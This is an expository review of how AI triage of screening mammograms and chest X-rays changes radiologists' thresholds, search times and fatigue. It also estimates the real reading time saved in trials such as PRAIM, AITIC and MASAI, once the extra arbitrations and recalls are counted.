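No published medical experiment appears to have directly tested whether hard exams tire readers sooner. Such an experiment would compare readers' fatigue and accuracy on lists of the same type of exam, with the same number of cancers but different shares of easy and hard cases. Researchers have varied the share of cancers, as in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, but a list can contain more cancers without being harder.

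The nearest medical example is the fracture test set that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed, but every reader saw its easier X-rays before the harder ones. The blink recordings might be more useful because Chen and colleagues showed each reader the 40 cases in a different random order. Some readers must therefore have met several hard cases in a row where others had easy ones in between. An analysis could test whether blinks lengthened more during the hard runs, but the researchers did not report one.

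Psychologists have compared mixing easy and hard tasks with separating them, though outside medicine. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* describes a task in which distracting information made some trials hard by pointing to the wrong answer. People made errors on 6.8% of the hard trials and took 354 milliseconds to respond when those trials came in their own block, compared with 11.2% and 429 milliseconds when easy trials were mixed in.

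This is the opposite of what one would expect if easy cases worked as short rests. According to the researchers, people adjust their caution when they know what kind of trial is coming, but can't when the two kinds are mixed. A radiologist who knows that the software has already removed the easy exams might similarly read more slowly and carefully. But each trial lasted less than half a second, and the comparison did not measure fatigue.

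In another experiment, mixing easy and hard tasks made no detectable difference. *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations* tested 40 people on visual judgements at six levels of difficulty. One group did each level in a separate block, and the other did the levels mixed together. Accuracy fell from 93.5% at the easiest level to 63.0% at the hardest, with no significant difference between the groups. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect, and neither study resembles two hours of reading mammograms.

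Changing the mix could also affect accuracy without tiring anyone. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, trained clinicians had to recognise simulated tumours, and the images they had just seen influenced their next judgement. *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* cites similar errors among experienced pathologists reading cervical smears, and suggests that borderline cases are the most susceptible to this bias. Filtering would put more borderline exams back to back. An experiment on the mix would need to measure fatigue separately, because accuracy could fall in the first ten minutes, before the readers had time to tire.

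## How do readers change when more of their cases are abnormal?

Filtering raises the share of abnormal exams on a list, which can change a reader's decisions before fatigue sets in. People who expect to find something tend to look for longer, flag more cases and miss fewer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is why Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expected filtering to raise sensitivity even if it tired readers. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory test sets, and none comes from filtered lists.

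### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers without medical training to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, which resembled X-rays of luggage. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

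False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests a stricter decision threshold. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports the same pattern among newly trained airport screeners and among cytologists reading cervical screening tests. When targets are very common, the threshold loosens, and people make more false alarms and fewer misses.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied the share of pictures that contained a target. As targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence before reporting one and gave up sooner when they found nothing. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change, nor did the time they took to report a target that was present. The results fit the multiple-decision model described earlier, which has separate thresholds for reporting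 a target and giving up.

Reading time depends on which of the two thresholds moves more. A reader who gives up later spends longer on every normal exam, while one who only becomes more willing to flag a suspicious spot need not spend any longer. It is still unclear which threshold moves more. For displays of moving objects, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the extra misses when targets are rare to something other than giving up early. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known abnormal cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. It also notes that people in some experiments fall into the habit of answering "absent". A radiologist who has to complete a report seems less likely to do this.

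The best summary of these experiments is the meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). It pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. People's thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which means the average person looking for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people looking for common ones. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ.

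The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and very few were below 1%, the usual range in breast screening.

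#### Does the effect need feedback?

The shift was much larger when people learned after each search whether they had been right. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same in an online study of 803 people, from novices to doctors. They sorted pictures of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. They were less willing to call a picture melanoma when 20% of the pictures showed it than when 50% did, but only when they received feedback.

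Screening radiologists get very little immediate feedback, and Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the effect in such jobs.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse, though this seems unlikely on a filtered list. In experiments where people judged whether dots were blue or purple, they called more of the purplish dots blue once blue dots became rare. By the same logic, a radiologist who sees more obvious disease might start to dismiss faint abnormalities. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has mostly just removed the usual effect rather than reversing it.

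A reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal can also carry over from one list to the next. In the skin lesion study, after a set with 50% melanomas and feedback, people were more willing to call a lesion cancer in the next set, whatever its prevalence of melanoma. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first. A reader who alternates between filtered and ordinary lists might therefore keep some of the looser threshold when reading the ordinary ones, although sets without feedback had no clear effect on the set that followed.

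#### Boredom as an explanation

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, connect the prevalence effect to monotony. They had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, prevalence explained little of the difference in misses.

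If that applies to radiology, filtering would help by making the work less boring, as underload theories of vigilance predict. But one result fits this explanation poorly. Rare targets should be most boring during the long runs of searches with nothing to find, yet on searches without a target, the two groups did not clearly differ in how often their minds wandered. The difference appeared only on searches that contained a T. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the prevalence effect but not all of it.

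### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran their experiment in the clinic because radiologists cannot read thousands of mammograms for a study. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under invented names to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half showed cancer, but they were spread so thinly that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that any case had been inserted. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

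The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

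A looser threshold explains only part of this improvement. The reported rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If d′ had stayed at 1.4 while false alarms rose to 27%, the miss rate would have fallen from 30% to about 23%, but it fell to 12%. The rest of the improvement could be luck, since there were only 50 cancers, or the radiologists may have looked more carefully.

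The two settings also differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real woman depends on them. But a false alarm in the clinic sends that woman for further tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences for a patient. That difference could make radiologists more willing to flag a case in the laboratory, even if both lists had the same prevalence.

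The researchers knew about this weakness but could not avoid it. Raising prevalence to 50%, or even 10%, in a working clinic would have revealed the experiment immediately. A laboratory list at 1% prevalence would have needed thousands of normal mammograms.

Wolfe later suggested that perhaps half of screening errors come from the rarity of cancer. Fifty fairly subtle cancers are limited evidence for that estimate, which also assumes that prevalence caused the whole difference between clinic and laboratory.

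In the laboratory session, the six radiologists read for about three hours from a list where half the cases had cancer, and still missed fewer cancers than their practice did in ordinary work. Fatigue may have made them worse towards the end, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

### Longer looks at normal chest X-rays

The effect of expectation is easier to isolate if the images stay the same and only the instructions change. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice, while a camera tracked their eyes. Lung lesions were present in 15 of the X-rays. Before each viewing, the researchers either told the radiologists how many abnormal X-rays to expect, sometimes falsely, or gave no number.

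The radiologists looked at the X-rays for longer, and at more points on them, when they expected more disease. The information Reed gave them did not make any X-ray harder to interpret, so the extra time came only from their expectations.

Across the whole experiment, radiologists appeared to spend roughly twice as long on a normal X-ray when they expected more of the set to be abnormal. In figures compiled by Fanshawe (2015) in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, they spent 8.5 to 10.3 seconds when they expected 30% of the set to be abnormal, and 17.1 to 18.3 seconds when they expected 73%.

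But no radiologist read under both conditions. A follow-up analysis, *Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?*, gives the results for each group separately.

| Group | Abnormal X-rays the group expected, of 30 | Seconds per normal X-ray | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 15 | 11.8 | 73% |
| 2 | 15 | 17.0 | 53% |
| 2 | 22 | 18.3 | 45% |
| 3 | 15 | 14.5 | 64% |
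| 3 | No number given | 18.6 | 59% |

When both groups expected 15 abnormal X-rays, group 2 spent five seconds longer on each normal X-ray than group 1. This difference accounts for more than half of the apparent rise from 8.5 to 18.3 seconds. Within the groups, time per normal X-ray rose by 39% in group 1 and 8% in group 2. Compounding the two increases gives a rise of about 50% as the expected number of abnormal X-rays goes from 9 to 22. This estimate is based on only 11 of the 22 radiologists, because the eye-tracking results don't cover the rest.

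Group 3 took 28% longer when it was not told how many abnormal cases to expect than when it expected 15. Uncertainty might therefore slow readers as much as a high expectation does. A department that starts filtering without explaining what the new list contains could slow its readers in both ways.

Readers spent most of the extra time on normal X-rays. On abnormal ones, group 1 slowed by only about 7% and group 2 did not slow, presumably because finding a lesion ends the search whatever the reader expected. In breast screening, nearly all of the remaining exams are normal, so most would be the type that slowed readers more.

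The radiologists gained little from the extra time. Reed and colleagues found no significant change in the area under the ROC curve, though that measure does not detect a change only in the threshold for calling a case abnormal. When groups 1 and 2 expected more disease, their specificity fell by eight or nine percentage points, while sensitivity rose from 87% to 92% in group 1 and stayed at 93% in group 2. The groups were too small to establish differences of that size. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers had predicted more false alarms when readers expected more disease, but concluded that their data did not support this. They described the radiologists as "searching more, and possibly hesitating more".

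Later work on chest X-rays did find more false alarms. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that made cancer seem more or less likely. As the title indicates, radiologists flagged too much when they expected cancer more. Littlefair, Brennan and Reed report in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* that higher expectation also led radiologists to search for longer.

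#### When does a reader stop looking?

Fanshawe offers a simple mathematical account of why expectation should lengthen a search. Suppose a reader begins with a probability π that an X-ray contains a lesion and has searched a share p of it without finding one. If the reader never overlooks a lesion in the part already searched, the probability that one is still there is

(1 − p)π / (1 − pπ)

A reader who expects half of the X-rays to be abnormal starts each one with a 50% probability that it is abnormal. That probability falls to 33% once the reader has searched half of the image without finding anything, and to 17% after 80% of the image. If readers stop once the probability falls to some fixed level, those who start higher have to search more of the image.

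The reading times in the first report by Reed and colleagues fit this model well. They match a reader who stops searching once the remaining probability of disease falls to about 16%. That reader would search 56% of the image at a stated prevalence of 30%, 81% at 50% and 93% at 73%. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because it relies on comparing different groups of radiologists and assumes that they search at a steady speed and never recheck an area. Still, the model explains how longer reading can be a reasonable response to a list with more disease, without any fatigue or loss of confidence.

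### When half of the women have cancer

A reader study published in 2024, directly relevant to filtered breast screening, used mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Researchers selected 758 women screened between 2010 and 2013, half of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three breast radiologists carried out the full double reading, including discussions of flagged exams, first without AI and then, after at least six weeks, with it. The researchers did not tell the radiologists what share of the women had cancer, and they compared the results with other radiologists' decisions on the same exams in ordinary screening.

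| Reading of the 758 exams | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers and wrongly recalled 118 more healthy women. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously loosened their thresholds. Even the discussions, which are meant to weed out false alarms, cleared only 13 of the 444 exams that a radiologist had flagged.

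A looser threshold would explain the direction of both changes but cannot easily explain the size of the fall in specificity. The d′ values in the table, calculated from the reported rates, show that the study radiologists were much worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If d′ had stayed at 2.4, a threshold loose enough to reach 81% sensitivity would have lowered specificity only to about 94%, adding 17 false alarms. The other 100 or so extra false alarms seem to come from weaker discrimination, although the bell-curve model behind this estimate may not hold for such a large shift.

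A good explanation for the weaker discrimination is that the study radiologists had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or information about symptoms. A dense patch that has looked the same for six years is reassuring, but a reader without the old images can't know that it hasn't changed. The original readers had the biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported.

Two differences besides prevalence could have lowered the readers' threshold for flagging a case. The study's three radiologists were not the original readers, and three are too few to average out personal habits. Their decisions also didn't send any woman for further tests. The study therefore supports the claim that radiologists flag more on a list full of cancers, but it gives no usable estimate of how much more they would flag on a filtered list.

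With AI support, the radiologists flagged exams less readily, moving part of the way back towards how they read in ordinary screening. The researchers had set the software to flag about as readily as an average radiologist on an ordinary list, and the readers moved closer to that level. After seeing the AI result, one reader withdrew 66 flags and added two, and the other withdrew 102 and added four. As a group, the readers missed 39 cancers with AI that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

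A department could use this to keep its readers' thresholds steady after filtering, but the lost cancers are a reason for caution. Readers most often withdrew flags for subtle signs such as distorted tissue, and these are likely to be more common among the exams that software does not clear.

Double reading an exam took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 seconds with it. Timing stopped when a reader decided to flag or clear the exam, and there are no times for the original readings. The study therefore can't show whether readers slow down when their list has more cancer.

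### How far does filtering raise prevalence?

Half of the cases were abnormal in Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, the chest X-ray experiment and the Karolinska study. The two examples below use invented but plausible numbers to show how differently filtering would change a screening list and a hospital list.

| Illustration | Before filtering | AI removes | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
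| Screening mammograms | 70 cancers in 10,000 exams (0.7%) | 6,400 exams, 2 of them with cancer | 68 cancers in 3,600 exams (1.9%) |
| Hospital chest X-rays | 500 abnormal in 1,000 (50%) | 250 normal X-rays | 500 abnormal in 750 (67%) |

On the filtered screening list, 3,532 of the 3,600 women are healthy. A reader would see a cancer about once in 53 exams, compared with once in 143 before filtering. To reach the 50% prevalence in the laboratory studies, the software would have to remove 9,860 of the 10,000 exams without removing any cancers.

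On such a list, a threshold shift as large as the one in the Karolinska study would lead readers to find about 13 more of the 68 cancers but wrongly flag about 1,100 more healthy women. Readers would presumably notice that most of their extra flags were false alarms long before their threshold moved that far.

The expected change in readers' behavior depends on whether they respond to the absolute or the relative increase in prevalence. In mammograms, cancer prevalence rises by only 1.2 percentage points, but that makes cancer 2.7 times as common. In chest X-rays, the share of abnormal exams rises by 17 points, which makes them only a third more common.

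In their meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found that each additional percentage point between two prevalence levels was associated with a further threshold shift of 0.054 standard deviations. At that rate, filtering would shift the threshold by a negligible 0.06 standard deviations for mammograms and by 0.9 for chest X-rays. Both figures are extrapolations, because the data cover gaps of 25 to 48 points between low and medium prevalence.

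At very low frequencies, the ratio may matter more. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in airport luggage. It found that detection rose logarithmically with frequency, so each doubling of frequency brought a similar gain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not radiologists, but the result suggests that an increase in frequency from 0.7% to 1.9% could improve detection noticeably.

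The same research suggests a limit to that improvement. In the game, how often players missed a target depended on how common that kind of target was, and some signs of breast cancer are far rarer than cancer as a whole. Architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. If filtering kept every such exam and removed 64% of the others, it would still appear in fewer than 0.14% of the remaining exams, within the range where players missed most targets.

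#### Should a reader become more willing to flag?

These experiments differ from filtering in an important way. When an experimenter adds more targets at random, an ambiguous picture becomes more likely to contain one, so a looser threshold is sensible. Filtering removes exams based on how they look. Suppose one in 50 women with a certain faint shadow on the mammogram has cancer. If the software removes thousands of other mammograms that look plainly normal, the risk for a woman with that shadow is still one in 50.

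A reader who recalled a woman more readily because the list contains more cancer would be overestimating her risk, unless the software detects signs the reader cannot see. In that case, the software's failure to clear her exam is new evidence and would justify a somewhat looser threshold for recall. Readers may not make this distinction, particularly if they notice only that they find cancer more often than they used to.

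A longer search could be worthwhile in any case, if readers now stop too early. Fanshawe's formula gives a rough estimate of the extra time. A screening reader who stops when the chance of an undiscovered cancer falls to one in 1,000 would search 86% of each normal mammogram at 0.7% prevalence. At 1.9%, the same reader would search 95%, which would take about 10% longer. If the reader stopped at one in 500 instead, the increase would be 25%. For chest X-rays, a reader who stops when the chance of an undiscovered abnormality falls to 16%, as in the fit to Reed's data, would search 12% longer when the abnormal share rises from 50% to 67%.

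The stopping points for mammography are invented, and the formula leaves out everything a reader takes in at first glance. But increases of this size are plausible compared with the 8% and 39% increases in Reed's groups. In the German example, the 43 remaining mammograms already take 48 minutes, so searching each one 10% longer would add about five minutes.

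## How much reading time does filtering save?

Trials of AI in breast screening usually report a fall in "workload", measured as the number of readings. Reading time falls by less, because the exams that software clears tend to be the ones people read fastest.

Suppose software removes a share f of the exams on a list. Let e be the mean reading time of the removed exams and h the mean for the remaining ones. Then

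share of time saved = f·e / (f·e + (1 − f)·h)

The numerator is the time readers would have spent on the removed exams, and the denominator is the time for the original list. If the removed and remaining exams took equally long to read, the formula would reduce to f, and removing 64% of the exams would save 64% of the hours.

Suppose the easy exams take 30 seconds each and the others take 90. In a list of 100 exams, the 64 easy ones take 32 minutes and the other 36 take 54 minutes. Removing the easy ones saves 32 of the 86 minutes, or 37%.

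Readers may also slow down once the easy exams are gone, since people tend to search longer when they expect more disease. If they take 20% longer on each remaining exam, those exams take 65 minutes instead of 54, and the saving falls to 25%. The saving would disappear if they took 59% longer.

At the original speeds, a radiologist or pathologist can read about 140 mixed exams in a two-hour session, 50 of them the slower kind. After filtering, they can read 80 exams in the same time, all of them slow. If sessions stay the same length, a department can therefore save over a third of its reading time while the number of slow exams each reader handles per session rises by 60%.

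### What the trials counted

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is the best source of measured reading times for exams the software tagged as normal (a mean of 39 seconds) and for the others (67 seconds). Its radiologists worked from ordinary lists. The 56.7% reduction in workload comes from what the researchers call a fictitious scenario, in which nobody reads the exams tagged as normal. Given the mean times, that reduction would save 44% of reading time, as calculated in the first section.

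Those times cover only the exams that radiologists read in the AI company's own viewer. Some radiologists read the tagged exams there and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so they contributed many easy readings to the averages and few hard ones. If they were fast readers, the gap between 39 and 67 seconds is too wide. The viewer also had a tab that lined up the tagged exams for quick reading, and for part of the study it had no tool for enlarging all four views together, which radiologists want for suspicious cases. The tab, the missing tool and the normal label itself would all widen the gap further. The saving compared with reading without AI could therefore be somewhat more than 44%, though it would reach 57% only if the tagged exams took as long as the others.

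The Spanish AITIC trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested filtering directly and found that it cut workload, measured as the number of readings, by 63.6%. Radiologists read only 36% of the exams, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomised 105,915 women and kept at least one human reader for every exam. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% fall in screen-reading workload. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Reading 90% of exams once instead of twice removes 45% of all readings, which would account for almost exactly the reported fall. The researchers did not measure reading time.

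The largest percentage comes from a simulation on 55,589 French mammograms, but it covers only second readings. In France, only exams that the first reader considers negative get a second reading. The software rated 76.6% of the exams low-risk, and the researchers estimated that skipping the second reading for these could cut that work by about 77%. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, describes the AI as a first reader. But the study's title, which Yao and Chae (2026) cite in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, calls it a safety-net reader for mammograms already classified as normal or benign. A human would still do every first reading. If nearly all exams now get two readings, the total number of readings would fall by about 38%, half the figure in Murphy's headline.

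The next table converts these counts into time under two alternative assumptions: the other exams take 1.7 times as long as the low-risk ones, as in PRAIM, or three times as long, as in the illustration above. For MASAI and the French simulation, it treats every avoided reading as the second reading of a low-risk exam.

| Study | Low-risk exams get | Fewer human readings | Time saved at 1.7 times | Time saved at 3 times |
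|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | No reader | 64% | 50% | 37% |
| PRAIM scenario | No reader | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| MASAI | One reader instead of two | 44% | 41% | 36% |
| French simulation | One reader instead of two | 38% | 33% | 26% |

AITIC avoided far more readings than MASAI, but at the higher ratio the two save about the same amount of time. MASAI's saving shrinks little when readings are converted to time, because only about a tenth of its exams still needed two readings. MASAI's true ratio is probably above 1.7, since its high-risk tenth is more suspicious than the 43% of exams that PRAIM's software left untagged. A lone reader might also take longer over an exam when nobody else will check it, but there is no way to tell without timings.

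Filtering could save more time in tomosynthesis because each exam takes longer to read. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams in which radiologists would read only those the software rated high-risk. The number of human readings would fall by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected would be missed. The 70% is also a reduction in the number of readings, not in measured reading time.

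### When AI replaces one of the two readers

If AI does all the second readings, the readings it takes over are an ordinary mix of easy and hard exams, so total time spent on first and second readings should fall by about the same proportion as the number of readings. The time saving shrinks later, when people have to settle disagreements between the AI and the human reader.

Google's study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI. It used the past screening results of 115,973 women at five services. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, slightly less than half because exams that the software couldn't process kept two readers. Arbitrations rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The researchers concluded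 that total reading time would fall by 32%.

Nobody timed these readings either. Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings, based on a 2005 study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading 25. The 32% is therefore a weighted count, and it changes with the weight:

| Cost of one arbitration | Reduction in total reading time |
|---|---|
| 1 reading | 43% |
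| 5 readings (the study's assumption) | 32% |
| 8 readings | 25% |
| 10 readings | 21% |

Norwegian data suggest that an arbitration may take about as much radiologist time as eight ordinary readings in programmes that hold a meeting to discuss doubtful exams. Hovda and colleagues report that these discussions take 132 seconds on average and involve two or three radiologists, while an ordinary reading takes one radiologist about 41 seconds. The whole saving would disappear only if each extra arbitration took as much time as 25 readings, so replacing a reader with AI almost certainly saves some time. But the time saved may not be radiologists' time. Some British services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so AI would free radiographers there and give radiologists more of the most doubtful cases.

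People carried out the arbitrations in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 readers worked in pairs through 8,732 cases from two London centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. The published savings in reading time are 36% and 44% respectively, again counting each arbitration as five readings.

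These savings look too high. They match the published counts only if one divides the time saved by the time for ordinary readings alone, without the arbitrations the centres were already doing. With those arbitrations included, the savings are 33% and 34%, close to Kelly and colleagues' 32%. Including the double readings for 4,354 women whose exams the software excluded would lower the combined figure to about 31%.

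The number of arbitrations also depends on how readily the software flags an exam, which can vary between clinics. When Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently alongside live screening at two services, it initially flagged 11% and 12% of women for recall, compared with 4% and 5% for the first human readers. They had to adjust its threshold after about two weeks. A clinic that used the original threshold in live screening would have spent much of the saved time on arbitration.

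### Extra recalls can use up the saving

A recall takes far more of a radiologist's time than reading a screening mammogram. Hovda and colleagues assume that each recall takes one radiologist an hour, based on the schedules of Norwegian breast centres. At PRAIM's 39 seconds per low-risk exam, a radiologist could read 92 exams in that hour. A small change in the recall rate can therefore outweigh a large change in the number of readings.

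According to Norway's own figures, reading mammograms for its whole screening programme took 6.5 person-years in 2024, only 9% of the work done by radiologists at its breast centres. Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 person-years. If recall then rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, so the radiologists would have more work than before.

The same approach gives rough estimates for the trials, per 1,000 women screened. The next table assumes that each avoided reading would have taken 39 seconds, or twice that for tomosynthesis, and that each recall takes an hour. The recall rates for MASAI, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, come from its first analysis, covered in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

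| Study | Readings avoided | Reading hours saved | Change in recalls | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM scenario | 1,134 | 12 | 6 fewer | 18 |
| MASAI | 886 | 10 | 2 more | 8 |
| AITIC, flat mammography | 1,242 | 13 | 13 more | 0 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | 1,310 | 28 | About the same | 28 |

For flat mammography in AITIC, the extra recalls would cancel the entire saving in reading time. This is an estimate of how large the effect could be, not a finding of the trial, because it applies German and Norwegian times to Spanish clinics. If a recall took half an hour, about seven of the 13 hours saved would remain. The extra recalls also had a benefit, as the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women in flat mammography.

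AITIC's extra recalls must have come from the exams radiologists still read, because a woman whose low-risk exam was cleared without a reading couldn't be recalled. For the remaining exams, the radiologists had AI support and a higher proportion of cancers. Across both types of exam, recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. AuntMinnie describes this as noninferior to standard reading, but the trial's abstract reports the opposite.

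In the PRAIM scenario, filtering reduces recalls. Radiologists using the AI viewer had recalled 1,905 women whose exams carried the normal tag, 20 of whom had cancer. Without a human reading, none of the 1,905 would have been called back for assessment, but the programme would have missed the 20 cancers. The scenario also had 22 fewer consensus discussions per 1,000 women than ordinary double reading, which would save perhaps another two hours at Norwegian speeds.

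### How researchers time a reading

All of these estimates require a mean time per exam, which few hospitals record directly. Many systems log only when a reader finishes a case, so researchers take the gap between one finished case and the next as the reading time. Suppose a radiologist finishes one report at 10:00:00 and the next at 10:00:40, takes a phone call, and finishes a third at 10:07:10. Researchers would count six and a half minutes for the third exam, although the radiologist may have looked at it for 30 seconds. If a radiologist prepares several reports and signs them together, the first appears to take very long and the rest almost no time.

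Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, had to estimate reading time from the gaps between closed exams, because the American hospital's image archive recorded when radiologists closed an exam but not when they opened it. They used only residents' gaps, because senior radiologists often do other work between exams. They also excluded gaps of more than an hour and days on which a resident closed fewer than 30 exams. A shorter break, such as a 50-minute lunch, could still be counted as reading time.

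Other time stamps in the study were less reliable. Staff entered each scan's end time by hand, and for 5,327 of 16,579 chest scans, almost a third, the report appeared to be finished before the scan was. The researchers had to exclude these scans.

"Time saved" can be misleading because it may refer to patients' waiting time rather than radiologists' reading time. In one study, AI moved scans with a suspected blood clot in the lungs to the front of the queue, and during working hours the average wait for a report on a patient with a clot fell by 22 minutes. The radiologists still read every scan.

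The residents took an average of 12.1 minutes for a scan with a clot and 11.4 minutes for one without. If software could clear the scans without clots, the share of time saved would be close to the share of exams removed, because h and e would be nearly equal. But a scan without a clot may show pneumonia or a tumour, so software that looks only for clots could not safely take it off the list.

#### Long gaps and how to cut them

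Norway's screening system avoids part of the problem by timing each reading from when the radiologist opens a woman's exam until they enter a score. Even so, the 441,276 recorded times ranged from zero seconds to four hours and 47 minutes. Hovda and colleagues assumed that any time over ten minutes meant an interruption or a forgotten log-out. Those readings were 0.6% of the total, but removing them lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds, so they must have accounted for about 15% of the recorded time. The median was 25 seconds with or without them.

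The researchers then used one minute per reading in their calculations, partly because some of the work happens outside the recorded interval. Estimates for the same task are therefore 25, 41, 48 or 60 seconds, depending on the method.

In the English data on long sessions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculated reading times from the time stamps on successive decisions. They removed times over ten minutes but counted a break only after 20 minutes without a decision. A nine-minute absence would therefore look like a very slow reading of one mammogram, and a 15-minute absence would drop out of the reading times without ending the session. In their 2012 analysis, a break had to last more than an hour, so one session could include lunch.

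Pauses can also make filtering look more effective than it is. A rest between exams adds to the logged time of the next exam, whether that exam is easy or hard. This lengthens both averages by about the same number of seconds, which is a much larger proportion of the short one. Suppose that in the illustration with 30 and 90 seconds, ten seconds of each were rest. The true reading times would be 20 and 80 seconds, and removing the easy 64% would save 31% of the reading time instead of 37%. If the ten seconds were spent waiting for images to load, however, removing an exam would also remove its loading time, and 37% would be right.

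#### Means, medians and test sets

Many readings are short and a few are much longer, so the choice of average matters. PRAIM's medians of 16 and 30 seconds give a saving of 41% when put into the formula, close to the 44% from the means. But a manager who used the medians to plan the day would allow 37 minutes for 100 unfiltered exams that take 85. Total hours depend on the mean because the few long readings take up much of the day.

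The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had the same difficulty. Readers took an extra look at 1,345 exams that the AI had flagged, and about 90% of these looks took no longer than the average routine reading, 59 seconds. The researchers concluded from this that the extra looks did not increase overall reading time. But most routine readings are also faster than the mean when a few long ones pull it up. In the English sessions, the mean was 69 seconds, but half the readings took 36 seconds or less. Even short extra looks add time, and 1,345 of them at 59 seconds each would take 22 hours.

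GEMINI's readers dismissed flagged exams faster than they recalled them, and they dismissed over half after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms. This suggests that many exams that software flags take an experienced reader little time, at least when earlier images are available. A filtered list with many such exams would save more time than the illustration's factor of three implies.

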